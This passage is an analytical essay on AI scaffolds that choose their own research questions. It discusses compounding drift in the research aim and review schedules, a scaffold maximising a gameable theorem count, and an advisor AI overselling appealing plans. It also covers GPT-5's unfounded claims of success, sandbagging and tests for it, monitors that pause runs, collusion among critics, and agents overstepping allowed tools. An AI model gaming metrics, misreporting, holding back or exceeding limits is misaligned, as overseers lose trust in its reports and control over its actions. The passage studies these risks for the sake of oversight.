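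So far the scaffold has held a goal that a person wrote. Suppose it now also picks its own questions. Our mathematician asks it to study how opinions spread in networks and comes back a month later.

A misunderstanding at the start could affect everything that follows, even though every proof may be correct. If the scaffold wrongly assumes the researcher wants the smallest number of switches, it will look for theorems about that number, choose follow-up questions about it and save useful lemmas. When she chose each question herself, she found this error in a single answer and discarded it.

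Smaller errors can accumulate too. Suppose the scaffold chooses 100 questions, each building on the last, and each choice has a 1% chance of replacing the scientist's aim with a slightly different one. The original aim never returns by itself, but the scientist notices and corrects the change whenever she reviews the work.

| She reviews the work after every | Number of reviews | Expected number of questions that serve the wrong aim |
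|---|---|---|
| 100 questions | 1 | 37 |
| 25 questions | 4 | 12 |
| 10 questions | 10 | 5 |
| 1 question | 100 | 1 |

Ten reviews avoid most of the waste and take a tenth of the effort of checking every question. This gives some support to Drexler's idea that people can guide research from outside the loop. But it is optimistic to assume that she always notices. In the Aletheia study, specialists had to examine valid proofs closely to discover that many of them answered a question Erdős hadn't meant.

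The scaffold also needs a way to decide which questions are good, and may have only a rough substitute for her judgment. Suppose it counts new theorems that Lean accepts. She already knows the easy argument that people with three friends each can make at most 3n/2 switches. The same argument gives 5n/2 for five friends, 7n/2 for seven, and so on without end. Each theorem is correct and technically new, so a scaffold that maximises the count could spend the month proving them. A person would stop after the first because she would know that the others don't serve her purpose.

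She could have the scaffold propose questions and then approve them herself, as users of the AI co-mathematician approve its goals. Much then depends on what the system learned to aim for when it makes proposals. Drexler compares advice that aims to produce results with advice that aims to produce results if the client accepts it. Suppose one research plan is worth 10 if she follows it and has a 30% chance of appealing to her, while another is worth 6 and has an 80% chance.

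| | Value if followed | Chance that she accepts | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
| Plan B | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |

A system whose objective is to produce results will recommend B and has an incentive to oversell it. If the system instead judges each plan only by its value if she follows it, it will recommend A and has no incentive to persuade her. Drexler prefers the latter design but warns that competition may favour systems whose advice is merely appealing. Some methods for training research judgment already tend to reward appealing ideas. Tong and colleagues, for example, rewarded Scientific Thinker when a judge liked its ideas, and nobody found out whether the ideas would have worked.

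Reviewing a research agenda also differs from checking an answer against a question, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. An agenda may contain forty reasonable questions and still leave out the one that matters. OpenAI came to a similar conclusion about safety in long runs, where each action can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The company therefore built a monitor that checks the run as it develops and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed earlier failures with the new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor.

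Such a monitor looks for broken rules, and a poor agenda may not break any. Drexler would add several critics with different information and objectives, since one is enough to expose a bad proposal. He argues that systems are unlikely to collude when they are numerous and diverse and don't remember earlier problems. Copies of one model are less diverse than he recommends, so if one overlooks a question when it writes the agenda, another may well overlook it too.

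The harm from a bad agenda depends on the field. In pure mathematics, it would mostly waste time and computing power. In AI research, a company might use the results to train its next model, which could then choose the next agenda. Drexler thinks basic AI research is relatively safe to automate because it has no direct effect on the world, and he would concentrate human control on applications. His argument is less reassuring when a training method can go from an experiment to a company's own research agents within weeks.

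### What people still need from the model

Having a person hold the objective doesn't help if that person has bad intentions. Drexler says that powerful AI services could help malicious people, and a model that readily adopts any goal would be especially useful to them. Even a careful, well-meaning person can guide the research only by what the model tells her and does for her.

The researcher needs honest reports, above all about failures. Dobriban could check GPT-5's unfounded claims of success himself. A researcher who manages a hundred runs has to rely more on summaries, and may plan the next month's work around a lemma that no run proved. An honest account of where a run got stuck also helps her choose which approach to try next. Ending each run after an hour gives a model no particular reason to be honest, especially if its training rewarded answers that looked complete.

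The model also has to try. If it held back on certain topics, its failures would look just like failures on hard problems. The scientist might then abandon good questions, and the model would have influenced her research agenda without choosing any of the questions. To catch this, she can mix in problems of similar difficulty whose answers she knows but hasn't published, as the First Proof team did. If the model does much worse on her own questions than on these, it may be holding back, or her questions may be harder than she thought. A lack of effort doesn't have to be deliberate, since the agents in Kirgis's study gave up early without any sign of a motive.

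The model also has to stay within the task. It should use only the tools and data the scientist has allowed, ask before going further, and stop when the run is over, even if one more step would solve the problem. This becomes harder as models become more persistent, because a model that gives up easily rarely reaches those limits. A developer can test this by setting tasks that can't be solved within the rules and counting how often the model reports that they can't be.
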